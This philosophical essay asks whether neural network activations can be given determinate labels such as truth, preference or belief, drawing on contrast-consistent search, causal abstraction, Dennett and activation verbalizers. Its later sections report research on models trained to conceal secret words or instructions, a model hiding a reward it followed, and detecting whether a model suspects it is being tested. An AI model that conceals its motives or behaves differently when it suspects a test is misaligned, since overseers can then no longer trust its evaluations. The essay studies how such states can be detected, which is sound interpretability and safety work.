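Requiring that the network use a state doesn't rule out the swapped reading either. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, list three conditions for a state to represent a property: the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property. The first input carries information about whether the top switch is up, the network uses that information to control the lamp, and a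 faulty wire could make the input wrong. The input meets all three conditions equally well if the property is instead that the bottom switch is opposite a switch that is up.

### Armstrong's unlabeled boxes

In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, who had worked on the argument about planners and rewards, distinguished three levels of access to an agent. With black-box access, an investigator can run the agent in any situation and record what it does. With white-box access, they can follow the agent's algorithm, but its parts are unlabeled. With structured white-box access, they also know what each module means, for example that one holds the agent's beliefs.

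Many algorithms produce the same behavior, and many sets of labels fit the same algorithm, so complete access to one level doesn't determine the next. Armstrong thought that a preference for simplicity helps a great deal in inferring an algorithm from behavior, but not in inferring labels from an algorithm. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare someone studying a neural network to a physicist who can see and move every particle in the universe. They argue that even with such complete formal knowledge, there is still a system to explain.

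In Armstrong's example diagram, observations feed two modules, labeled "beliefs" and "preferences", and both feed a third, labeled "action selector", that chooses the action. If we swap the first two labels, every arrow still connects the same kinds of module, so nothing in the diagram shows the mistake. He also labels a module "Tuna" to emphasize that a diagram by itself rules out no label.

The lever robot, for example, gives L a score of 0.9 in the bedroom by multiplying 0.9, its estimate of how likely L is to leave the room clean, by 1, the value of a clean room. Someone could instead read 0.9 as how much the robot values the result of L, and 1 as how confident it is of getting that result. Both readings give the same score. If the engineer halves the 1, the robot cares half as much about cleanliness under the first reading and is half as confident of the result under the second.

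An interpreter can also redraw the boundaries between modules. The belief and preference modules could shrink to wires, leaving everything else inside the action selector. This produces the indifferent planner, which acts the same way whatever its preferences are. Or the preference module could expand until only a small part is left to choose actions, which produces the greedy planner. Such diagrams can be simpler than the intended one because they don't have to specify where one module ends and another begins. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true division into parts. They think the best division depends on what a researcher is trying to explain, just as a biologist may study an organ or its cells.

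Armstrong concluded that labels have to come from added assumptions about what beliefs and preferences are like. One of his suggestions is that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, so new observations should affect the preference module less. Under that assumption, the robot's 0.9 would be the belief and its 1 the preference if the 0.9 changes whenever the robot sees a floor and the 1 never changes. The assumption is sensible but can fail, because a person's desire for lunch can disappear within half an hour while their belief that Paris is in France lasts a lifetime.

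For humans, Armstrong would add many more assumptions, such as that a red face and shouting signal anger. He left open how many an interpreter needs. A few might be enough to sort a brain into plausible modules, or beliefs, preferences and biases might be so tangled that even a long list of examples wouldn't separate them. There may also be no preference module to find, if a preference is something that observers infer from many parts of the brain at once.

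### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without such assumptions in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They designed contrast-consistent search (CCS) to find out what a language model knows. Training a supervised probe requires someone to label examples as true or false, and people can't do that for questions they can't answer. They tried to replace the labels with the logical constraint that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

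CCS starts from yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" It turns each one into two statements, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and records the model's activations for both. It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and does the same for "No", so that the final word doesn't give the difference away. A linear probe then converts each set of activations into a number between 0 and 1, which is supposed to be the probability that the statement is true. If p⁺ is the probe's number for "Yes" and p⁻ its number for "No", the loss for that question is

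[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

Training minimizes the probe's average loss. The first term penalizes inconsistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second penalizes low confidence, because otherwise a probe could reach zero loss by outputting 0.5 for everything.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Inconsistency | Lack of confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
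| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Reversing the sign of every parameter in a linear probe turns each output p into 1 − p. If the outputs were already consistent, this only swaps p⁺ and p⁻, and the loss stays the same. A probe for truth and a probe for falsehood therefore score equally well.

Burns and colleagues acknowledged this. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for bias, were right 67.2 percent of the time, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7 percent of the time. But they scored CCS by calling its two groups "true" and "false" in whichever way gave the higher accuracy, so they still needed the correct answers to decide which group was "true".

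They also suggested that, in principle, conjunctions could show which group is the true one without labels. "A and B" is false whenever either A or B is false, so if we mistake the false group for the true one, "and" will seem to behave like "or". This test works for English because we already know which word means "and". An interpreter who didn't know could take the false group for the true one and translate "and" as "or", and every logical relation would still hold, much as Quine's linguist could keep the rabbit-parts translation by retranslating "is the same as".

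Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can achieve zero loss without tracking truth or falsehood, because any division of the questions into two groups works. Suppose a probe gives the "Yes" statement a 1 and the "No" statement a 0 if the question mentions an animal, and does the reverse otherwise. The two numbers always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero even though the probe only detects whether the question mentions an animal.

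Their second theorem starts from any probe, perfect or not. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the one we want, we replace each of its two numbers for that question with 1 minus that number. This lets us produce any pattern of answers without changing the loss. The proof uses a corrected version of the confidence term because the original favors low numbers. Under the original loss, a probe that has to give the same number every time does best with 0.4. With the correction, reversing a probe never changes its loss, even if its outputs are inconsistent.

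The theorems show that such probes exist, but a linear probe might not be able to express them, and training might not find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of movie-review prompts for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Many of the CCS probes then perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed", while accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character named Alice, the probes predicted her opinion. Probes on a model with more training in following instructions were less affected, though they too were affected when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

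Even "Alice's opinion" may be the wrong label for what these probes found. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes could be detecting whether the word Alice used matches the word at the end of the prompt. Both descriptions fit the results equally well.

Methods published after these two papers have the same difficulty. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes one that searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. To test the method's limits, the paper includes a task in which the better of two poems is always the one that mentions the sun. The model was told only to pick the better poem, and the method did no better than guessing.

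Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested a range of such methods on harder data in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). One dataset contained political claims that varied in both accuracy and political leaning. Most methods picked up the leaning even when the prompt specified accuracy, and none was reliable across all the tests. For probes trained without labels, Canavan and colleagues still used the correct answers to decide whether a high score meant true or false.

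CCS can still work on a recent model. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), 70 of 100 CCS runs on Google's Gemma 3 correctly classified at least 90 percent of held-out factual questions. But the direction that separates true statements from false ones can shift during a conversation, so a label that was right at the start may later be wrong.

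### Newman's objection

CCS failed because many features have the structure it was designed to find. The mathematician Max Newman made a more general version of this point in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell. Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning how its parts are related, and not what the parts or relations are like. Newman answered that we would then know little more than how many things there are.

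The staircase network has five parts: two inputs, two internal units and an output. Each input feeds both units, and both units feed the output, which makes six connections. We can define the same structure on five numbered coins by saying that coins 1 and 2 each "feed" coins 3 and 4, and that coins 3 and 4 each "feed" coin 5. These six pairs count as a relation because in logic a relation is just a set of pairs. We could do the same with any five things. So if we know only that some relation with this structure exists, we know only that there are at least five things.

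Russell wrote to Newman that his own claims about structure had been "either false or trivial", and that he hadn't really meant to say that we know nothing except structure.

When an engineer says that one unit feeds another, she means that changing the first changes the second. Turning over one coin doesn't change another, so an arbitrary relation between coins fails this test. Interventions therefore answer Newman's objection to Russell as long as the interpreter is talking about particular units. But in a real network, one piece of information may involve thousands of units, so researchers also choose what counts as a part. They look for a function of the activations that behaves like the variable they have in mind. If every function is allowed, Newman's objection returns, because they can choose parts to fit the structure they want to find.

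### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, worked out how much freedom this gives. They studied causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network runs a particular algorithm. A researcher picks a variable in the algorithm and trains an alignment map, a reversible function that turns the network's activations into a new list of numbers, some of which are supposed to hold the variable. The researcher then runs the network on two inputs, copies those numbers from one run into the other, converts the list back into activations and lets the network finish. The test succeeds if the output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap. The share of successes is called the interchange-intervention accuracy.

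Sutter and colleagues proved, under five assumptions, that every algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to almost any network that solves the same task, if there are no limits on the map between them.

| Assumption | How plausible it is |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs can be listed one by one | True of text and digital images |
| Different inputs produce different activations in every layer | Almost certain for an untrained transformer, the usual design for language models, if we ignore rounding |
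| In every layer, some activations would produce each possible output | Can fail in theory, but seems to hold in practice |
| The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order | Likely for large networks |
| The network solves the task | True of most networks that anyone would want to explain this way |

The map can work roughly like a codebook. Every input leaves its own trace in the activations, so the codebook can list, for each trace, the value that the algorithm's variable would have for that input. When the researcher copies in a value from another run, the codebook supplies activations that lead to the output the algorithm would give. The theorem covers only interventions that use values from real inputs, so the codebook always has an entry for them.

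The result does not apply to the staircase network, which violates the second assumption. Its internal units have the same values whether only the top switch or only the bottom switch is up. No codebook could recover from those values which switch is up, so an algorithm that first checks the top switch has no match in those units. Larger networks usually lose much less information about their inputs.

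In the experiments, the maps did even better than the theorem guarantees. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has a variable for the order in which the two names appear. Sutter and colleagues matched it to language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, although the smaller ones had never learned the task. With flexible maps, they reached 100 percent accuracy even on untrained models with random weights. On a second task, which asks whether two pairs both contain identical objects or both contain different ones, they got over 80 percent from an untrained network.

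The maps generalized poorly to test sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training. For one comparison-task algorithm, accuracy also stayed at about 50 percent with every kind of map tested, so a map that exists in theory can be hard to learn. Linear maps, which can only rotate the activations, gave more believable results. For the largest model, their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but couldn't give a principled reason for allowing only linear maps.

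This weakens the case against structural rivals. The engineer ruled out interpretations of the lever robot by changing particular numbers inside it. If a rival's defender may choose any function of the activations as the place where a number is stored, the rival can pass the same tests. Looking inside the network eliminates structural rivals only if we also assume something about how networks store information.

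Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a careless definition, almost any physical object runs almost any program. They accept that the network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense. But most of the algorithms explain nothing, because a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new cases. Suppose a child is shown two shapes and two faces, and can tell whether both pairs match or both differ. If she does it by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, she should be able to do the same with arrows once she can tell up from down. But a codebook compiled from shapes and faces wouldn't help her with arrows, because it has no entry for them.

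This is a good reason to reject a codebook, but it doesn't help us choose between labels. Suppose the child has one internal state for each pair, which is 1 when the two items are the same and 0 when they are different. If we instead read 1 as "different" and 0 as "same" for both pairs, we still predict that she gets every answer right, because the two states agree in exactly the same cases. The flipped reading predicts her success with arrows just as well. Geiger and colleagues can reject it because they assume that the system's inputs and outputs already have contents. An interpreter with unlabeled access can't assume this.

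### When a linear map is still too free

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that requiring linear maps doesn't remove all the false matches either. Its example is a language model that makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects. An added neuron records whether the subject is masculine or feminine, but it has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. A simplified version with two numbers shows what can go wrong. The neuron's value, g, is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". The other number, n, controls the verb and is −1 for "is" and 1 for "are". Since "man" and "woman" are both singular, n is −1 for both.

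We can describe each state by the pair g and n − g. The map to this pair is linear, and adding the two numbers always gives back n.

| State | g | n − g | n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Man" | −1 | 0 | −1 | "is" |
| "Woman" | 1 | −2 | −1 | "is" |
| "Man", with g copied from "woman" | 1 | 0 | 1 | "are" |

Under this new description, copying g changes the verb, as if the model used a plural verb for women, even though the gender neuron is connected to nothing. The verb changes because changing g while holding n − g fixed also changes n.

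Sutter and Yao's group then produced the same effect in a real model, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They also found a match that could easily have misled researchers. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one, and a widely used benchmark suggests that language models might do something similar. The group found two dimensions in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B through which they could remove the carried one, so that the model answered 81 instead of 91. But deleting both dimensions only lowered accuracy on such sums from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. This isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, but it strongly suggests that the model doesn't normally use those dimensions to carry. Further experiments can expose false matches like this one because such matches, like structural rivals, imply something about how the model works.

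### Churchland's unlabeled axes

In the 1980s, long before large language models, the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position in a space of activations, with one axis for each unit. Similar concepts are close together, so a network's positions for red and orange would be closer to each other than to its position for blue. On this view, we compare what two people mean by comparing where their concepts lie.

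In 1992 Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that Churchland hadn't said what the axes stand for. A point at 3 on one axis and 5 on another might be a color or a flavor. Two people's points can be in the same place only if their axes measure the same things, and saying that two axes measure the same thing already means saying that two states have the same content. Churchland was therefore assuming the sameness of content he was supposed to explain.

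Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell found a way to compare networks without labeling the axes. They trained networks to classify colors, with different numbers of internal units and different color encodings. They then showed two networks the same color samples and, in each network, measured the distance between the activations for every pair of samples. If red and orange are close together and far from blue in one network, the same should be true in the other. The two networks' distances were highly correlated, even though the axes of one had no counterparts in the other. Churchland used these results in 1998 to answer Fodor and Lepore, who remained unconvinced.

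The experiment shows that two spaces can be compared before anyone has labeled their axes, but it doesn't show what either space represents. Laakso and Cottrell knew that the points stood for colors because they had chosen the samples, and they knew which points to compare across the networks because they had shown both networks the same samples. An interpreter given only the two sets of activations, in no particular order, would know neither of these things.

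### Structures that fit only one way

We may still be able to do without the second piece of information, and this is the best reason to think that structure can settle more than Newman allowed. Suppose three patterns of activation are at distances of 3, 4 and 5 from each other, and three towns are 3, 4 and 5 miles apart. Of the six ways to pair the patterns with the towns, only one gets all the distances right. If two of the distances were equal, two pairings would work, and if all three were equal, all six would. The more symmetries a structure has, the more ways there are to relabel it without changing it. A structure with no symmetries can't be relabeled this way unless we change what we are matching it to.

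Human language seems irregular enough for this to matter. In a word embedding, each word is a list of a few hundred numbers, learned from the words that tend to appear near it. In 2017 Alexis Conneau and colleagues tried to translate between embeddings trained separately on English and Spanish, without a dictionary or any matching sentences. They rotated one set of words toward the other until a program could no longer identify which language a word came from, then used the most reliable matches to improve the rotation. For about 82 percent of the English words they tested, the nearest Spanish word was a correct translation, which is about as good as a method that starts with a dictionary.

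Quine's linguist had to watch rabbits and ask questions, but Conneau's program could tell the Spanish word for "dog" from the Spanish word for "cat" using only text. A dictionary that swapped the two would put them in the wrong places relative to thousands of other words. Similar evidence might distinguish truth from falsehood in CCS. The loss used only the relation between a statement and its negation, which is the same in both directions, but people probably use true and false statements differently.

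The method depends on the two structures being alike. Conneau's program translated only about 44 percent of words correctly from English to Russian, and in 2018 Anders Søgaard and colleagues found that it failed almost completely for Finnish and Estonian. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues used a similar idea to translate between different models' embeddings of whole texts rather than single words, again without any matching pairs.

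A match like this pairs up two systems without interpreting either. English speakers learn what "perro" means from the match because they already know what "dog" means. Someone who knows neither language would learn only that the two words correspond. If "dog" and "perro" both referred to the complements of dogs, as in Quine's example, the program would match them in the same way.

Matching a network directly to the world doesn't avoid this problem, even though the world doesn't need interpreting. The three patterns fit the towns in only one way because we assumed that distances between activations stand for miles between towns. Three ships with the same spacing would fit just as well. Even if we consider only the towns, we can rearrange them so that each pattern is paired with the wrong one, as long as we also change what the distances stand for. A distance of 3 between two patterns would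 then mean that the towns originally paired with those patterns are 3 miles apart, so all the numbers would still be correct. To rule this out, an interpreter needs a reason to think that the distances stand for miles rather than this contrived alternative, and the network's structure doesn't provide one.

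## How activations are given labels in practice

An interpreter can't tell from a network's structure alone that a distance stands for miles. Even so, researchers label activations with terms such as "true", "preferred" and "being tested", and sometimes use these labels to predict a network's behavior very well. They take the labels from something they can already interpret and extend them to states they can't. In 1975, the philosopher Daniel Dennett examined this procedure as applied to a brain.

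### The critic and his son

Dennett (1975), in *Brain Writing and Mind Reading*, described Sam, a reputable art critic who praises, buys and promotes his son's mediocre paintings. Sam may know that the paintings are poor and do it out of loyalty, or his love for his son may make him think they are good. Both explanations fit everything he has done so far, and both will fit his future behavior, because if he is only being loyal, he will never admit it. Many people still feel that he has one belief and not the other, and Dennett asked whether a brain scientist could find out which.

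The scientist would start by matching beliefs that Sam doesn't hide with states of his brain. She would then use these matches as a "Rosetta Stone" for reading the belief he does hide. The real Rosetta Stone helped scholars read two Egyptian scripts because it has the same decree in Greek, which they could already read. Sam's ordinary conversation corresponds to the Greek. The scientist has to understand it before she looks at his brain, so unlike Quine's linguist, she starts with a language she already understands. She also has to assume that Sam's brain stores the belief he hides in the same way as the beliefs he admits to.

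Dennett found the idea tempting but suspected it was incoherent, though he couldn't prove it. He listed six conditions that "brain writing" would have to meet, and they carry over fairly easily to networks.

| Condition | Why the scientist needs it | What it requires of labels for activations |
|---|---|---|
| A grammar | She has to read beliefs she hasn't examined yet | The labels combine, so that each new statement doesn't need its own probe |
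| Physical differences | Different symbols must differ physically | Different contents have different activations |
| Salience | A detector must be able to pick the symbols out | A fairly simple probe can find them |
| Fit with the subject's life | A record of eye-muscle tension isn't a store of beliefs, because people have no beliefs about it | The labels mostly agree with what the system openly says and does |
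| A reader | Something must use the writing to produce behavior | Changing the state changes what the system does |
| Consistency | If a belief comes out as "My brother is an only child", the translation is probably wrong | The labels mostly fit together logically |

Accurate information isn't enough to meet the fifth condition. Dennett mentions a code in the locust's nervous system that tracks wing position. When researchers replaced this signal with a random one, the locust flew just as well.

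He also proposed a test. A scientist who can read brain writing should be able to write it, so suppose she rewires Tom to believe, falsely, that he has an older brother living in Cleveland. A friend in a bar asks Tom whether he has any brothers or sisters, and Tom mentions the brother. Then the friend asks for the brother's name. Tom may wonder aloud what he was talking about, or he may insist that he is an only child with an older brother in Cleveland. Either way, the scientist has made him produce a sentence without giving him a belief. To give him the belief, she would have to insert many others that fit with it. (Joan Straumanis pointed out to Dennett that Tom might also make up the rest himself, without noticing.)

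Even a perfect reader of brain writing would miss some beliefs. Dennett believed that New York is not on the moon, that tweed coats are not made of salt, and endless other things like these. No brain has room to store them all separately, so it must work many of them out when it needs them. If the mechanism that does this relied only on stored sentences, it would need a second mechanism to select which sentences to use, the second would need a third, and so on. Dennett concluded that a brain must hold some information in a form other than writing. A network may hold its goals in such a form too, in which case no probe will find a stored statement of them.

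### Information and use

Chalmers finds two principles behind most theories of what gives a mental state its content. On the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the right conditions, such as those in which the system evolved or learned. For example, certain neurons represent edges because they fire when an edge is in view. On the use principle, a state represents whatever it directs later processing and behavior toward. For desire, this means roughly that a system wants an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true.

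Theories that define a state's content by the information it carries work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Theories that define content by how the state is used handle those concepts better but often leave several contents possible, so many theories combine information and use. Researchers also combine them when they train a probe to test whether an activation carries information, then intervene on the activation to test whether the network uses it. A probe would find information in the locust's wing signal, but an intervention would not show that the locust uses it.

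Passing a test of use isn't always enough to pass Dennett's test. Kevin Meng and colleagues found the layer of a language model, GPT-J, that mattered most when it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They then altered that layer so that the model answered "Rome". The altered model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, so it did better than Tom. But the new belief, if it was one, worked in only one direction. Chalmers reports that the model didn't name the Eiffel Tower when given the words "Rome has a tower called".

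### Whose tile is on e4?

Kenneth Li and colleagues' Othello network learned the game only from lists of moves. To train a probe for the tile on a given square, the researchers needed to know which tile was there after each move, and they worked this out from the rules of Othello. To apply the rules, they had to already interpret each input as a move to a particular square. Othello's starting position looks the same when reflected in a diagonal, so every legal game is still legal after the reflection. Someone who saw only sixty unexplained symbols could therefore interpret a network state that represents a tile on d3 as representing a tile on c4, provided they reflected all the other squares as well.

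A second ambiguity arose over how to label the tiles. Li's team labeled them black or white and needed nonlinear probes to recover these labels. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes worked if the tiles were labeled "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move. Friedman and Duede (2026) use this case in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* to warn that researchers may project their own concepts onto a network.

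| Tile on e4 | Player about to move | Whose tile it is |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Mine |
| Black | White | Yours |
| White | Black | Yours |
| White | White | Mine |

If the network records whose tile it is and whose turn it is, those two facts determine the tile's color. But a linear probe can't compute the color from them, for the same reason that no weighted sum of the two switches could control the staircase lamp. A nonlinear probe can, so the information principle doesn't favor either set of labels unless we add Dennett's demand for salience and prefer the set that is easier to find.

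Li's intervention couldn't settle whether the state means "black" or "mine" either, because changing a black tile to a white one on any single move also changes whose tile it is. To tell the two apart, we could copy the state for a black tile on e4 from a position where Black is about to move into one where White is. If the state means "black", the network should still make moves that suit a black tile on e4, whereas if it means "mine", the network should now make moves that suit a white one. The two readings differ about what stays the same from one move to the next, so how the network uses the state can distinguish them even where the information the state carries does not.

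Probes for truth have had trouble with Dennett's first condition. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier on affirmative statements, and Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that it failed on negated ones. The classifier had therefore not found a general code for truth, which would cover both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". Lennart Bürger and colleagues offer an explanation. They found two directions in the activations of language models, one that separates true from false statements in general and another whose sign depends on whether the statement contains a negation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't tell the two directions apart.

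Jiahai Feng and colleagues came closer to a grammar, on a small scale. They trained one probe for names, another for countries and a third to detect which name goes with which country. By combining the three, they could read off a claim such as "Greg lives in Italy" without training a probe for it.

### Probing for preferences

There is no rulebook for working out what a language model wants, as there is for the tiles on an Othello board. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, took their labels from the models' own choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders. They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that this formula matched the choices as closely as possible:

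P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, another outcome has 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the parrot with probability Φ(1), or about 84 percent of the time. This worked well for the largest models because their choices were consistent enough. They chose x over y, y over z and z over x in fewer than 1 percent of the triples tested.

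Mazeika and colleagues next trained linear probes to predict the average and variance of an outcome's utility from a model's activations. In larger models, the probes accounted for the models' choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. They concluded that these models contain representations of utility.

Probes can't distinguish between interpretations that fit their labels equally well, and every interpretation that fits the model's choices also fits the labels. For example, if we negate both the planner and the reward, the same probe measures how much a model dislikes each outcome, and the model always picks the one it dislikes more. The most striking hidden preference in *Utility Engineering* was inferred from a model's answers, not its activations. By the fitted utilities, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny any such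 preference if someone asked. Its other answers revealed the preference, whereas Sam's answers would never reveal one.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested probes of this kind more stringently in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had two models, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 122B, choose between tasks from a pool of 6,000, including math problems, everyday requests and harmful requests. Probes trained on 4,000 tasks predicted utilities for unseen tasks with correlations of 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The probes still did well on whole topics excluded from training.

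A probe could do this by detecting the kind of task, without detecting any preference. To check, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on a text encoder, a model that turns text into numbers but makes no choices. They then told Gemma to act as an evil character. In each case, they subtracted the average score for harmless tasks from the score for harmful ones.

| Source of the activations | Default assistant | Evil character |
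|---|---|---|
| Gemma | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Only Gemma's score changed sign. Both probes used the same conversations, so the content of the text doesn't easily explain the difference. The researchers also tested whether the direction found by Gemma's probe affects the model's choices. When they added the direction to the activations for one task's description and subtracted it from those for the other's, Gemma's rate of choosing the first task rose to about 99 percent. Reversing the change lowered the rate to about 1 percent, while a random direction had no effect.

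The same methods had no comparable effect on Qwen, even though its probe was the more accurate of the two. The direction may be like the locust's wing signal, or Qwen may use it in a way these methods don't reach. Gilg and colleagues also found that several directions at right angles to one another track preferences on tasks like those used in training, so they don't claim to have found the only one.

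"Preference" may not be the right word for Gemma's direction either. The same probe also separates true statements from false ones, by nearly two standard deviations. A state that is higher for tasks the model picks and for true statements might be a kind of liking, or it might be closer to approval or assent. Steering the choice between two tasks doesn't settle this, since a model could pick a task because it likes the task or because it represents that choice as the correct response. The same problem arises with Armstrong's unlabeled boxes, where it is unclear which module holds the beliefs and which holds the preferences.

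The evil character also tests whether one set of labels can be extended to another set of goals. Its utilities had a slightly negative correlation with the default assistant's (−0.15), yet the probe trained on the assistant still predicted them weakly, with a correlation of 0.24. But for a version of Qwen that further training had turned into a sadist, a probe trained on the ordinary assistant was almost useless for predicting the sadist's preferences, and vice versa. The sadist wasn't concealing anything, so its preferences must have been coded differently for some other reason. In a smaller Llama model, however, probes did transfer between characters created by training.

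### Describing activations in words

A probe predicts only the property it was trained to predict. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them in English. They used about a million training examples from three sources.

| Task for the oracle | Where the correct answer comes from |
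|---|---|
| Describe the instructions that a model is following | The people who built the dataset wrote the instructions |
| Answer yes or no, such as whether a review is positive | Existing datasets with labels |
| Predict the words just before or after a passage | The text itself |

They then tested the oracles on models that concealed information. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma had each learned to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The prompts didn't contain the word, and the oracle's training had included no activations from models altered this way. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method of reading activations. In another test, a model followed coded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle identified the instructions 59 percent of the time, against 52 percent.

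This is almost exactly Dennett's procedure. The oracle learned from cases where someone knew the answer, then applied what it had learned to secrets. Karvonen's team could check the results because other researchers had planted those secrets.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns, though, that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from the text, as any reader could. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a good test of this. Each of four base models had three versions, one trained to conceal the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". All three versions of each base model processed the same text, but the descriptions of their activations named the right secret at 14 to 27 percent of positions. Reconstructing the text can't explain why the same text led to three different answers.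 Still, finding "moon" in a description doesn't show what attitude the model has toward the word. The model might want to hide the word, want the user to guess it, or just be about to give a hint.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an attempt to label activations without using questions and answers. The method uses two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into a short English description, and the reconstructor turns that description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstructed activation close to the original. The pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation.

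Reconstruction alone can't give the words their meanings. Suppose the verbalizer swaps the words "reward" and "penalty", and the reconstructor swaps them back. The reconstruction is just as accurate, but every description that mentions rewards is wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the objective doesn't require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved.

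They solved this by first training both copies on English descriptions written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which was shown passages of text and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. A penalty then kept the verbalizer close to the style of those descriptions. The labels in this supposedly unsupervised method are therefore based on one model's guesses about another, which are in turn based on how people write about thinking.

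Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction rewards a description for identifying a state, whether or not it describes the state's role correctly. In their example, a description lists apologetic words, such as "sorry", that activate the state, and adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The list of words may be enough for reconstruction. If so, replacing the claim about bad news with a claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class would hardly change the score.

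Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence to the contrary. When they deleted individual claims from descriptions, removing a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one. But all of these claims were about the text the model had read, not what the model was doing with it. The share of false claims also stayed about the same throughout training. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes a stricter check, in which a separate model answers questions using only the description. This should catch more mistakes about the text, but there is no text to check a description of a motive against.

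### Does it believe that it is being tested?

Developers want to know whether a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, so a verbalizer that could detect this suspicion would be very useful. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 was tested on whether it would do damage while writing code, descriptions of its activations showed signs of this suspicion in 16 percent of cases, though the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26 percent on a popular set of programming problems and below 1 percent in ordinary conversations with users. The researchers sampled 50 positions from each transcript and counted the transcript if the description of at least one position mentioned a test, so the figures are not the model's own estimates of how likely it is to be in a test.

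Nobody can look up what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that ought to affect the belief. They rewrote test questions to make them more realistic. One multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. They also added and subtracted a direction computed from prompts that told the model it was being tested. The measure generally moved as they expected.

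Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that detects artificial prompts or exam formatting would have changed in the same way. Rewriting the chemistry problem removed the exam format along with the reason to suspect an exam. A better comparison would keep the format and give the model good evidence that nobody was testing it.

Another experiment comes closer to Dennett's test. A prompt for Opus 4.6 included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and then the user asked for a random odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. At one point in the prompt, the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a reward for even numbers. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in these descriptions, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after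 a random change of the same kind.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description had captured a belief. Šekrst and Geld think it shows only that the state affects the choice. The state might be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency toward a certain kind of answer, and the edit would have the same effect in each case. Dennett's friend in the bar would also ask whether the altered model says that 42 would be penalized, and whether it warns another player about even numbers. If the model only switches to odd numbers, it is in the same position as Tom.

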